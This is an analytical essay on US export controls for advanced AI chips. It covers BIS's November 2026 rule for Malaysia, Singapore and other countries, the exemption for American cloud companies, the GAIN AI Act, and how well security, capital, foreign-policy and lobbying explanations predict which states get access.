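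The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted that American companies making chips in Malaysia may export them only to the United States (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). But he rejected any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign firms from investing there and making chips for their own markets. The November rule concerns chips that Malaysia imports, so his answer leaves open how far the country will help to restrict rentals to Chinese firms.

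Singapore had been cooperating before the rule. Its officials joined American ones in inspecting Megaspeed's site in 2025 and interviewing its chief executive.

Companies went further than the rule required. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship existing server orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule.

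The license requirement has worked much like a ban, at least at first, because companies don't yet know what BIS will approve and one wrong shipment could hurt them far more than a lost sale. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call in Malaysia for clearer guidance and more support for companies.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI developers to move training to China and keep running models abroad. That would increase their need for chips at home, whether licensed, Chinese-made or smuggled. The rule may therefore make smuggling more profitable, because it closes a legal route to advanced chips. According to Grunewald, financing filings suggest that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, already rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings.

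### What explains the list?

Security concerns explain the remote access control well. Banning a sale achieves little if the customer can rent the same chip in a neighboring country, and BIS applied the limit to data centers in allied countries and to American operators abroad. The control is harder to reconcile with the January decision to consider selling H200s to China itself. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's best chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, so the two policies can coexist, but a Chinese developer could now need one license to rent 800 H200s in Johor and another to buy them for Shanghai, both reviewed case by case.

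The country list fits the security explanation less closely. It covers the places where most of the known smuggling occurred, and it came after the evidence had grown, both of which fit a security motive. But officials had been investigating Megaspeed for two years, and they tightened the rules only after the scandal at Nvidia had made inaction embarrassing. The exemption for American companies can be defended on security grounds, since US courts can punish them more easily. Still, Super Micro is American, so nationality is only a rough guide to who can be trusted.

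Foreign policy helps to explain the threats. Import restrictions would hurt a country's exporters, most of whom have nothing to do with chips, and the power to add countries gives Washington leverage over states not yet on the list. Anwar said Malaysia had presented its position to Trump, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the US Trade Representative, so chips have become part of a wider negotiation. The Treasury Department helped write the rule, which BIS announced. Its involvement fits either explanation, because Treasury both enforces financial sanctions and takes part in trade talks with China.

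BIS gave selected Emirati buyers license-free access only four months before it took such access away from Malaysian buyers. G42's safeguards are a security reason for the difference, but the UAE's help in the war and its investment pledges very likely played a part too.

Money and electricity add little to an explanation of which countries were listed. Malaysia's own operators lost license-free access even though the country had attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. But that money was going into Malaysia, while the Gulf states had promised to invest in the United States.

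Lobbying is the weakest explanation for the list, since Nvidia lobbied and lost. It may better explain why the five countries were excluded, since American cloud companies kept their access to those markets while their local competitors lost it.

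## Why are American cloud companies treated better than foreign ones?

When BIS ended license-free access for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries in November 2026, it let American companies there keep that access. The UAE's draft agreement also favored American companies, giving them four-fifths of the chips, and American users can have up to two-thirds of those approved for Qatar. US officials therefore judge buyers by company as well as by country, and a US headquarters is a buyer's most consistent advantage.

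### One data center, three owners

Suppose an American cloud company, a local one and a Chinese-owned one each want to build a data center with 5,000 H200s, and none of them will rent to customers from China. Their treatment today would depend on the country:

| Location | American company | Local company | Chinese-owned company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | No license, if the exporter meets reporting requirements | License | License, with a presumption of denial |
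| UAE | No license for eight named companies and their subsidiaries; others need one | License, except for G42 and Core42 until April 2027 | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Germany | No license | No license | License, with a presumption of denial |

Coming from a trusted ally helps a German company at home and in other unrestricted countries, but not in Johor or Abu Dhabi. The Diffusion Rule would have treated such companies better, because firms from any top-tier country could have applied for universal approval.

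American companies still need licenses in some countries. The exemption in the November rule covers only the five newly restricted countries, so an American company needs a license in Saudi Arabia. In the UAE, a smaller American cloud company that BIS did not name has to apply for a place on the list, as Conventus Law explains. Greenberg Traurig notes that BIS has given applicants almost no guidance on what to submit. Foreign companies on the list also face fewer mandatory filings with the US committee that reviews foreign investment.

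The Chinese column shows the legal rules, which sellers may not always have followed. The South China Morning Post reported that top AI chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia for almost a year before BIS issued its guidance in May 2026. One unnamed industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. Although this estimate comes from only one person, it suggests that some sellers had stopped treating the requirement as binding.

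### Microsoft's licenses for the UAE

Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licenses to export AI chips to the UAE under President Biden. Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE* dates the approvals to 2024. Microsoft (2025) attributes them to its work to meet the licenses' cybersecurity and national security conditions. The licenses let the company build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s.

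In September 2025 Microsoft became the first company to get licenses for the UAE from the Trump administration. These covered the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, this time in the form of GB300s. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the two sets of licenses come to:

(21,500 + 60,400) × 4,992 ≈ 409 million TPP

That is about half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country under ordinary licenses through 2027.

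Under the September approval, Microsoft could ship roughly 5,000 to 7,500 Nvidia GB300s, depending on how it measured their equivalence to A100s. Fortune (2025) reported the approval as more than 60,000 chips, which makes it sound much larger because that figure counts A100 equivalents, and a GB300 is far more powerful than an A100.

G42's first license, in November 2025, allowed the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about five to seven times as many. BIS had also approved several billion dollars' worth of chips in October, none of them for G42, so G42 didn't necessarily do better than American companies as a group. But the size of its license suggests that Microsoft's main advantage was timing. Microsoft was running advanced chips in the UAE at least ten months before G42 had permission to buy its own.

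Officials have not published the security conditions on Microsoft's licenses. Microsoft called the safeguards for the September licenses "updated and stringent" but did not say what had changed. The best public guide to the conditions is Microsoft's binding agreement with G42 from April 2024, which requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and data protection, and to check who their customers are. Microsoft changed the agreement's text in response to comments from members of Congress and their staff.

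American companies also faced delays. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* describes how Commerce Secretary Lutnick held back licenses after Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, predicted that the company's work on security would open the way for other large American cloud companies. Asked in early November whether G42 would get the best chips directly, he said he thought that would be "part of G42's future", and it happened about two weeks later.

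The September licenses also seemed to conflict with what Trump had just said in a television interview, that the United States would keep the most advanced chips for itself. The remark and the licenses are easier to reconcile if a Microsoft-owned data center in Abu Dhabi counts as American.

Gulf governments promised to invest in the United States, whereas Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. The usual explanation, that investment in the United States helps secure access to chips, therefore does not fit Microsoft's case. If money helped Microsoft, it was because Washington wanted an American company to expand abroad.

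### Is an American owner safer?

Defenders of the preference argue first that US export law is easier to enforce against American companies, even though it applies to the chips no matter who owns them. If an American cloud company lets chips be diverted, US prosecutors can demand its records and charge its executives. A company in Johor may have neither records nor executives in the United States. Large American cloud companies also have government contracts and other business that they would not want to risk over one customer.

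A second argument for treating American cloud companies better is oversight, but it holds only if BIS can check their records more easily than a foreign company's, or has more reason to believe them. Any cloud company that rents out computing time, including a Malaysian one, keeps the chips, so it can count them and cut off a suspicious customer. This is a good reason to prefer renting to selling.

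The third argument is about market share. In its press release on the November rule, BIS committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". A Malaysian company that fills a data center with Nvidia chips is also adopting American technology, so this aim justifies an exemption for its American competitors only if Washington also wants American companies to earn the cloud revenue.

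Critics can fairly call that protection. BIS should decide on a license within 90 days, though the clock can stop. If each of the 5,000 H200s in the example would have rented for $2 an hour, which is an assumption, a 90-day wait would cost the local company:

5,000 × 24 × 90 × $2 = $21.6 million

An American company could be serving the same customers in the meantime, and some of them would not come back.

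A policy based only on security would probably exempt a Japanese or German company with audited data centers and exclude an American one with weak safeguards. A practical argument for exempting companies by nationality is that BIS can check where a company is headquartered much faster than it can audit a data center. Morrison Foerster lists January 19, 2027 as the last day for comments on the rule, so foreign cloud companies still have time to propose a standard they could meet.

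American ownership also does little for security if the company doesn't know who its customers are. Until November 2026, American cloud companies could rent chips to Chinese firms under BIS's long-standing reading of the law. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle, an American company.

The November rule deals with much of this problem. BIS now requires data centers to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control, and the limit on rentals to Chinese firms applies to American operators abroad. But this weakens the case for the exemption, because if every operator must check its customers in the same way, the remaining reason to favor American owners is that they are less likely to lose or resell the chips, or to lie about who is using them. That may be true on average, but BIS has published no figures to support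 it.

### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, championed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority by law. Before selling advanced chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo, a company would have had to offer them to American buyers and certify that no American orders were waiting.

A simplified example shows what this could do. Suppose Nvidia can make a million chips, has orders for 1.5 million, and fills the same share of every order. If the act then stopped the Chinese sales, the chips would go to everyone else:

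| Buyers | Chips ordered | Delivered without the act | Delivered with the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1,200,000 | 800,000 | 857,000 |
| Allied | 200,000 | 133,000 | 143,000 |
| Chinese | 100,000 | 67,000 | 0 |

A right of first refusal would give American buyers about 7% more chips, though the gain would probably be smaller in practice. Licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so redirecting them would have increased everyone else's supply by roughly 2%. The effect on China would be much greater, because the rule would in effect ban sales there as long as American customers want more chips than Nvidia can make.

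Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic supported the bill. Microsoft and Amazon compete with Chinese cloud companies for chips and customers, and Anthropic had long wanted tighter controls on China. Nvidia opposed the bill, saying that the company never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill would restrict competition. Huang called it even more harmful than the Diffusion Rule. The White House also urged Congress to reject it. The Senate passed the measure as part of its defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version that December.

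The act has not become law, though BIS's conditions for selling H200s to China include part of the idea. BIS can repeal those conditions at any time, which it could not do with a statute. Congress has since turned to stronger measures. On December 8, 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) named three export control bills in the new defense package, not including the GAIN AI Act. Banks now champions the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). If Congress bans those sales, the order of the queue will matter only for older chips such as the H200.

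### Who gets chips when there aren't enough?

Outside the sales to China, Nvidia largely decides which permitted buyers to supply first. It generally hasn't auctioned scarce chips to the highest bidder. Huang told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tries to "allocate fairly", and asked why it should allocate chips to a data center that wasn't ready for them. By that test, a buyer with a finished building and a power connection goes ahead of one that is still building. This favors large American cloud companies, which have many sites and can usually use new chips at one of them.

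Nvidia has never published a formula for allocating its chips, and personal appeals may play a part. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, told analysts in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had taken Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to dinner and begged him to take more of their money. That year, the Justice Department reportedly examined whether Nvidia penalized customers who also bought rival chips. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whichever product suits them.

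Nvidia does not necessarily put its biggest customers first. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips, which gives Nvidia a reason to cultivate customers that don't. It has invested in CoreWeave, a smaller American cloud company that grew quickly by renting out Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could favor a foreign buyer such as Humain for the same reason.

However, a license requirement makes a foreign buyer less attractive to Nvidia, which risks setting chips aside for an order that BIS then delays or refuses. Nvidia had learned from the H20 restriction how expensive this can be, which may be why it reportedly halted shipments to Southeast Asia before seeing which licenses BIS would grant under the November rule. A buyer that needs a license may therefore wait twice, first for BIS and then for a place in Nvidia's queue. The second wait is hard to measure because neither Nvidia nor its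 customers publish order and delivery dates.

### Who owns the world's AI computing power, and where is it?

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), the Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu distinguish between the country where AI chips are located, the nationality of the cloud company that runs them and the nationality of the company that designed them. To map all three, they reviewed what nine large cloud companies (three American, three Chinese and three European) offered customers at the end of 2024.

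The New York Times published a summary of their data in June 2025. Only 32 countries, about one in six, had AI computing hubs, meaning places where at least one of the nine companies rented out AI chips. American companies ran 87 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six:

87 ÷ (87 + 39 + 6) ≈ 66%

European companies ran less than 5%, although many of the hubs were in Europe. Most of the hubs used Nvidia's chips.

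These figures count hubs, and a hub with a few hundred old chips counts as much as one with 100,000 new ones. They also leave out companies such as Oracle, CoreWeave and G42, and any chips a company keeps for its own use. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), dealt with part of this problem by separating countries with chips suited to training models from those whose chips were better suited to running them. It called countries with neither "compute deserts".

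*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman et al., 2025) measured performance instead, using public information on 500 large AI systems. It found that about 75% of their computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and its figures for China are the least certain because Chinese companies have good reason not to disclose their chips. Both sets of figures predate the Gulf agreements of May 2025.

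Both studies find that American companies dominate. The Oxford data also show that a country can host AI data centers without owning any of them.

### What does a host country control?

The UAE has power over Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi. It can tax and inspect the data center, regulate what happens there, cut off its electricity or, in an extreme case, seize it. But seized chips would quickly lose value without Nvidia's software updates and replacement parts, and Washington could block further shipments. Normally, Microsoft decides who rents the chips and at what price, subject to American export law.

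A 2018 law allows American authorities to obtain data that an American cloud company controls, even when the company stores it abroad. In June 2025 a senior legal official at Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

This difference in treatment may not matter much to most users, because an American company's data center can serve a hospital or a bank as well as a local company's can. Microsoft estimated in late 2025 that 59.4% of people in the UAE used generative AI, the highest share in the world. The country reached that level before G42 could buy advanced chips directly.

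Who owns the chips matters more to a government that expects to disagree with Washington. The Emirati government already had Microsoft's data centers, yet it spent years pressing for chips that G42 could own. With its own chips, G42 can choose its customers and set its prices, though it still needs American permission to get the next generation. If G42 has to become a US company to keep its license-free access, the UAE could lose part of the control it bargained for, even though the chips would stay in Abu Dhabi.

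## How would each explanation have other states treated?

The UAE offered Washington money, electricity and help in a war, so its access to chips fits almost any explanation. States with only some of these advantages are better tests of the explanations. Switzerland is rich and trusted but has quarreled with Washington over tariffs. India is a vast market, but it buys Russian oil and has no alliance with the United States. Qatar has capital and gas, while Armenia has little of either. Kenya and Nigeria are legally allowed to import far more chips than they could power.

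### Who needs a license today

The license requirement for advanced chips applied to roughly 40 countries before November 2026, according to Capacity's *Washington* (2026), and BIS then added five. Buyers elsewhere can order chips freely unless the headquarters test or the limit on rentals to Chinese firms applies.

Switzerland, Norway and India are in A:5, the group for close partners, and don't need licenses. Qatar needs them because it is in D:4, the missile technology group. Armenia and Kazakhstan need them because they are in D:1, the national security group. In 2023 BIS gave most buyers in D:1 and D:4 a presumption of approval. Kenya and Nigeria are in neither a favored group nor a restricted one, so a bank in Nairobi, like one in Zurich, can order H200s without a license.

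Whichever explanation is right, American officials probably did not mean to treat Kenya like Switzerland. They more likely do so because the lists are old. D:1 consists mostly of communist and formerly communist states, and the United States was restricting sales to most of them long before large AI models existed. BIS reused the list for chips in 2023, so exporting them to Armenia requires a license partly because Armenia was once in the Soviet Union.

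### Switzerland, Norway and India

In 2024 Switzerland opened Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. The Diffusion Rule would have capped later Swiss purchases, but BIS never enforced it. In August 2025 Trump put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods. He agreed to cut it to 15% that November, when Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States. BIS did not change Swiss access to chips during the dispute.

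That is some evidence against the foreign-policy explanation, because a government that routinely used chips as a bargaining tool had a good opportunity to do so. A defender could reply that the tariff alone put enough pressure on Switzerland. The $200 billion doesn't support the capital explanation either, since Switzerland got a lower tariff in return and already had the chips.

Norway is a poor test because every explanation predicts the same treatment for a NATO ally with a $2 trillion wealth fund, cheap hydropower and no record of chip smuggling. It is still a useful baseline. In July 2025, OpenAI and two European partners announced plans for a data center near Narvik with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Those chips needed no license, whereas Saudi Arabia's Humain negotiated for months to get 35,000.

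India had a worse dispute with Washington than Switzerland did. In August 2025 Trump raised the tariff on many Indian goods to 50%, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil, and he did not lower it until February 2026. Indian companies could order chips freely throughout the dispute, and a government program had gathered about 38,000 AI chips for Indian researchers and startups by the end of 2025. When the two governments settled, they said they would expand trade in GPUs, which Washington wanted India to buy.

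India's treatment also counts against the security explanation, because BIS imposed no license requirement after Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian company had sent servers with AI chips to Russia. The size of the Indian market would explain why Nvidia and its customers want to keep trade open. A long-term American interest in India as a counterweight to China would also explain keeping it open. But if foreign policy explains both the tariff and the decision to keep chips out of the dispute, it could explain any outcome.

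### Qatar, Armenia and Kazakhstan

Qatar hosts the largest American military base in the Middle East and is one of the world's biggest gas exporters. In May 2025 the White House announced an "economic exchange" with Qatar worth at least $1.2 trillion, and in October Trump promised by executive order to defend the country. Qatar reached its agreement for up to 300,000 chips in November 2026, a year after Humain and G42 got their licenses.

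The capital and foreign-policy explanations both account for Qatar's result but not for the delay, because Qatar had offered money and friendly relations long before. Qatar may have asked later, since its wealth fund did not launch a national AI company until December 2025.

Armenia is a more revealing case. On August 8, 2025, its prime minister signed agreements at the White House on peace with Azerbaijan and on cooperation with the United States, including in AI. In November, Firebird, an American company whose founders have Armenian roots, said it had a license to send Nvidia chips to a data center in Armenia. In February 2026, around the time Vice President JD Vance visited, Firebird announced approval for another 41,000 GB300s, which would bring the project to 50,000 chips and $4 billion.

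Armenia's whole economy produces about $26 billion a year, so it could hardly have bought this access with investment in the United States. Nor did it have much power to offer. At the 2 to 3.1 kilowatts per chip that the Gulf projects imply, 50,000 chips would draw:

50,000 × 2 to 3.1 kilowatts ≈ 100 to 155 megawatts

That is 0.9 to 1.4 terawatt-hours a year, or 10–15% of the roughly 9 terawatt-hours Armenia generates. Armenia still had approval for more GB300s than Humain's first license allowed.

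The security explanation also fits poorly here. Armenia and Kazakhstan belong to a customs union with Russia, and in 2022 BIS and the Treasury named both as common transit points for restricted goods going there. Officials could still have judged this project safe, because an American company would run it and 50,000 chips at one site are easier to count than the same number spread among resellers.

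At a summit in Washington on November 6, 2025, Kazakhstan agreed to join the Abraham Accords, under which several Muslim-majority countries have normalized relations with Israel. During the same visit, it reportedly reached a deal, with American approval, for up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips. Kazakhstan had recognized Israel since 1992, so it gave up little by joining, but the announcement was valuable to Trump.

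Nobody has published the number of chips, but $2 billion would buy 25,000 at Firebird's $80,000 per chip, which includes the data center, or about 70,000 at the roughly $28,600 per chip implied by Humain's license, which doesn't.

Kazakhstan had less to invest than the Gulf states, but in September 2025 it had agreed to buy about $4 billion of American locomotive equipment. That suggests a broader version of the capital explanation, in which buying American goods counts as much as building American data centers. Even so, the chip deal coincided with the diplomatic event in both countries, and neither had made a pledge as large as those of the Gulf states.

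### Kenya and Nigeria

Kenya is one of the few African countries that the United States has named a major non-NATO ally. Nigeria's relations with Washington have been less steady, and in November 2025 Trump threatened military action there over the killing of Christians. BIS treats the two countries alike and requires no license for either.

Few chips have followed. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data center in Kenya that would run on geothermal power, starting with 100 megawatts. In 2025 the African technology company Cassava planned to install 12,000 Nvidia chips in Kenya, Nigeria and three other countries over several years, one-eighth of the number planned for the Narvik site alone.

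Power is a large part of the problem. Nigeria's grid typically delivers 4 to 5 gigawatts to more than 200 million people. A data center with 200,000 GB300s would need 400 to 620 megawatts, or 8–16% of that supply. So the capital and energy explanation describes Nigeria's practical access to chips quite well, even though it is wrong about the country's legal access.

Kenya and Nigeria may also keep their legal access only as long as they import few chips. Like them, Malaysia needed no licenses until its data centers grew and Chinese customers arrived. BIS's November rule lets the Secretary of Commerce extend the license requirement to other countries.

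### Does joining Pax Silica help?

Pax Silica is an initiative led by the US State Department to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. It aims to build a coalition that can compete with China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. Qatar and the UAE signed next (Hudson Institute, 2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries that had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

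India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, Norway in May and Kazakhstan in June. The European Commission also signed the declaration for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Switzerland, Armenia, Kenya and Nigeria have not joined.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little that anyone could enforce. They agree to reduce "excessive dependencies", coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in protecting sensitive technology. China is the obvious target, though the text never mentions it. Members will also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration sets no quotas or deadlines and does not mention export licenses.

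The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some Indian commentators nevertheless saw the group as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. American officials encouraged the idea that members would be treated as insiders. At the second summit, in June 2026, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau argued that critical technologies must stay with trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

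Singapore is the best test of that idea. It was a founding member, but 11 months later BIS ended license-free access for companies from Singapore and four non-member countries. Joining did not protect Singapore from the treatment that outsiders got. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that the Singaporean government was reviewing the rule.

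The timing for the other members doesn't show a benefit from joining either. Kazakhstan's reported approval came seven months before it joined, and Armenia got its chips without joining. Norway and India already had free access. The UAE and Qatar did gain access after signing, but the UAE's investment and its part in the war better explain its gain, and Qatar had much else to offer.

Membership might still matter in ways that are hard to see from outside. The State Department runs Pax Silica and can review license applications, so a member could get faster answers. If BIS now approves Singaporean applications in weeks but takes months over Malaysian ones, membership could explain the difference, but so could Singapore's better customs enforcement.

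In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed another declaration, which created five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). BIS filed the rule on Singapore and the other four countries the same week. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and asks who will pay for and monitor them. Neither the fund nor the project would give a member more chips.

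### How the predictions did

The table gives each explanation's prediction for a local company that wants to buy advanced chips. It covers only whether the company would be allowed to buy them, so it leaves out Kenya's shortage of electricity.

| State and treatment today | Security | Capital and energy | Foreign policy | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switzerland:** no license | Free access: hit | Free access: hit | Restrictions during the tariff dispute: miss | Free access: hit |
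| **Norway:** no license | Free access: hit | Free access: hit | Free access: hit | Free access: hit |
| **India:** no license | License after the reported exports to Russia: miss | Waits behind bigger investors: miss | Restrictions during the tariff dispute: miss | Free access: hit |
| **Qatar:** license; up to 300,000 chips agreed | Approval if safeguards are strong: unclear | Large approval: hit | Large approval: hit | Large approval: hit |
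| **Armenia:** license; about 50,000 chips reported | Refusal or a small order: miss | Refusal or a small order: miss | Approval after the peace summit: hit | Approval: hit |
| **Kazakhstan:** license; up to $2 billion reported | Refusal or a small order: miss | Refusal or a small order: miss | Approval after joining the Accords: hit | Approval: hit |
| **Kenya:** no license | Free access without a smuggling record: hit | License, with low priority: miss | Free access: hit | Free access: hit |
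| **Nigeria:** no license | Free access without a smuggling record: hit | License, with low priority: miss | Restrictions during the 2025 quarrel: miss | Free access: hit |
| **Singapore:** license since November 2026 | License after smuggling cases: hit | Free access: miss | Free access as a founding member: miss | Free access: miss |

The lobbying explanation correctly predicts eight of the nine cases, but this is weak support for it. Nvidia gains from almost any sale, so the explanation predicts access for every country. Anyone who assumed that all nine had access, without considering lobbying, would have scored the same. The explanation fails only for Singapore, the one case here in which officials took something away. Nvidia had a lot to lose there, since customers in Singapore accounted for about 18% of its billings in its 2025 fiscal year, although it shipped most of those goods elsewhere.

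The other scores depend on whether the state already needed a license. The security explanation correctly predicts the treatment of five of the six states that started with free access, while the foreign policy explanation predicts only two. For the three states that already needed licenses, foreign policy is right about all three and security about none. The capital and energy explanation does poorly in both groups. A defender could fairly restrict it to states that need a license, but even there it is right only about Qatar.

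The numbers are small, and some of the marks are arguable. Kenya has no smuggling record partly because it has so few chips to smuggle, and someone judging security by the quality of a country's export controls might have expected a license requirement there. It is also easier to say what an explanation predicts once the result is known. A fairer test would be to write down predictions now for countries whose position could soon change, such as Switzerland if it quarrels with Washington again, or Kenya if Chinese companies start renting chips there.

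### What can a state do to get chips?

| Strategy | When it would help most | How quickly it could work | How easily Washington could reverse the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and enforce export controls | If security decides access | Months for a law, years for a record of enforcement | Easily in law, though officials would have to explain what had changed |
| Invest in the United States | If capital decides | A day for a pledge, six months or more for a license | Easily, and the investment would stay in America |
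| Offer diplomatic or military help | If foreign policy decides | Days to several months | Very easily once the help is over |
| Hire lobbyists | If lobbying decides | Weeks for a meeting, with no reliable date for a result | Very easily, after a change of official or a scandal |
| Host American clouds | If capital or lobbying decides | One to three years to build | Less easily, because an American company would lose too |
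| Buy Chinese chips | If Washington refuses, or fears losing the customer | As soon as Huawei has chips to spare | It cannot recall the chips but can punish the buyer |

Adopting export controls has helped a country get easier access to American technology before. India joined three of the main international control regimes between 2016 and January 2018, and BIS moved it to Country Group A:5 in August 2018. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, but it lost its license-free access 16 months later, when its officials still didn't have complete records of who was importing the chips.

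Singapore's experience is more discouraging for honest governments. It investigated and prosecuted suspected smugglers, and those cases became some of the best public evidence that chips were being diverted through Singapore. A government that ignored the smuggling would have had a cleaner record. BIS could correct this incentive to ignore smuggling by publishing how it measures diversion and giving governments credit for enforcement.

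Diplomatic help has produced the fastest results. Kazakhstan got its reported deal during the visit on which it joined the Accords, Armenia got its first approval about three months after the White House summit, and the UAE waited about five months from the start of the war. But a state must have something Washington wants at that moment. Few have a peace agreement to sign, and such favors are hard to repeat.

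Hosting an American cloud company is slower but probably safer. In the five newly restricted countries, American companies can still install chips without a license, and Washington would hurt Microsoft or Amazon if it cut off the supply. In return, the host gives up control over who uses the chips. Armenia's project is in between, since Firebird is American but would be far easier to refuse than Microsoft.

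Hiring lobbyists is cheap compared with the other strategies, but there is no evidence from these nine countries that a foreign government's lobbyists got it chips. A state may do better to find an American seller that will argue its case, though even that failed for Singapore.

A state probably gains more from threatening to buy Chinese chips than from buying them. Huawei makes too few to supply many foreign customers, and in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei chips, then withdrew the statement within a day. Humain promised never to buy from Huawei as part of its case for a license. Such a promise is valuable only while Washington believes that the buyer might otherwise choose Chinese chips. Kazakhstan and Singapore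 have kept that possibility partly open by joining both Pax Silica and a Chinese-led organization for AI cooperation.

Whichever strategy a state uses, BIS can suspend a license or change a rule with little notice, but it can't easily switch off chips that have already arrived. A government that loses access therefore has a few years before its chips fall far behind, as long as it can still get spare parts and software.

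### Should states build their own capacity?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments have a reason to build their own capacity when another state can withdraw their access. They start from June 2026, when American licensing demands led Anthropic to disable its two best models worldwide. International users got the more widely used model back on July 1, less than three weeks after the order. By then the French president had warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

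Woodward and Rogoyski's main precedent is satellite navigation. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis. It rarely did so, but the possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe built its system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski expect allies to build their own AI for the same reason, since no assurance from the controlling state is ever fully credible.

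They recommend that smaller states concentrate on inference, which means running existing models, rather than on training their own frontier models. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would cost $3 billion to $5 billion and need 130 to 180 megawatts of power, and a country would have to keep spending to stay near the frontier. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government could have enough computing power at home for its sensitive work. It would store the weights of an open model there so that no foreign supplier could cut off its access.

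The smallest useful version is cheap. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running its open model, Kimi K3. At the two prices per chip used for Kazakhstan, that comes to:

64 × $28,600 ≈ $1.8 million for the chips alone

64 × $80,000 ≈ $5.1 million with a share of the data center

Kenya could afford such a system many times over and would not need a license. One system couldn't serve the whole country, but it could keep a few ministries working if a foreign service went down.

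The first argument against national capacity is that it depends on American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The center concludes that countries that build data centers to escape American cloud companies mostly come to depend on another part of the American industry. In March 2026, Capacity noted the same problem with the draft rule on worldwide permits, which would have required governments to ask Washington before building projects intended to make them less dependent on the United States.

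The comparison with GPS is weakest here because Europe had companies that could build and launch satellites. Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips, but US export law covers them there too. A government that wants a supplier beyond Washington's reach has little choice except China's Huawei, whose output is far smaller than Nvidia's. A government that fears losing access can stockpile American chips, but that means buying more from the supplier it is worried about.

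National projects also compete with more useful spending. Most successful cyberattacks exploit weak passwords and unpatched software, and Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think a poor state would get more protection by fixing those first. They also consider the objection that June 2026 was an exception, since the United States restored access within weeks and American companies lose money when it cuts off foreign customers. They reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. One episode isn't enough to settle whether they are right, especially about chips.

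So far most governments have responded by trying to get more American chips. Qatar signed a deal for up to 300,000 of them five months after the models became unavailable. India wants AI systems of its own, but its new supercomputer, which the UAE is paying for, will run on American chips.
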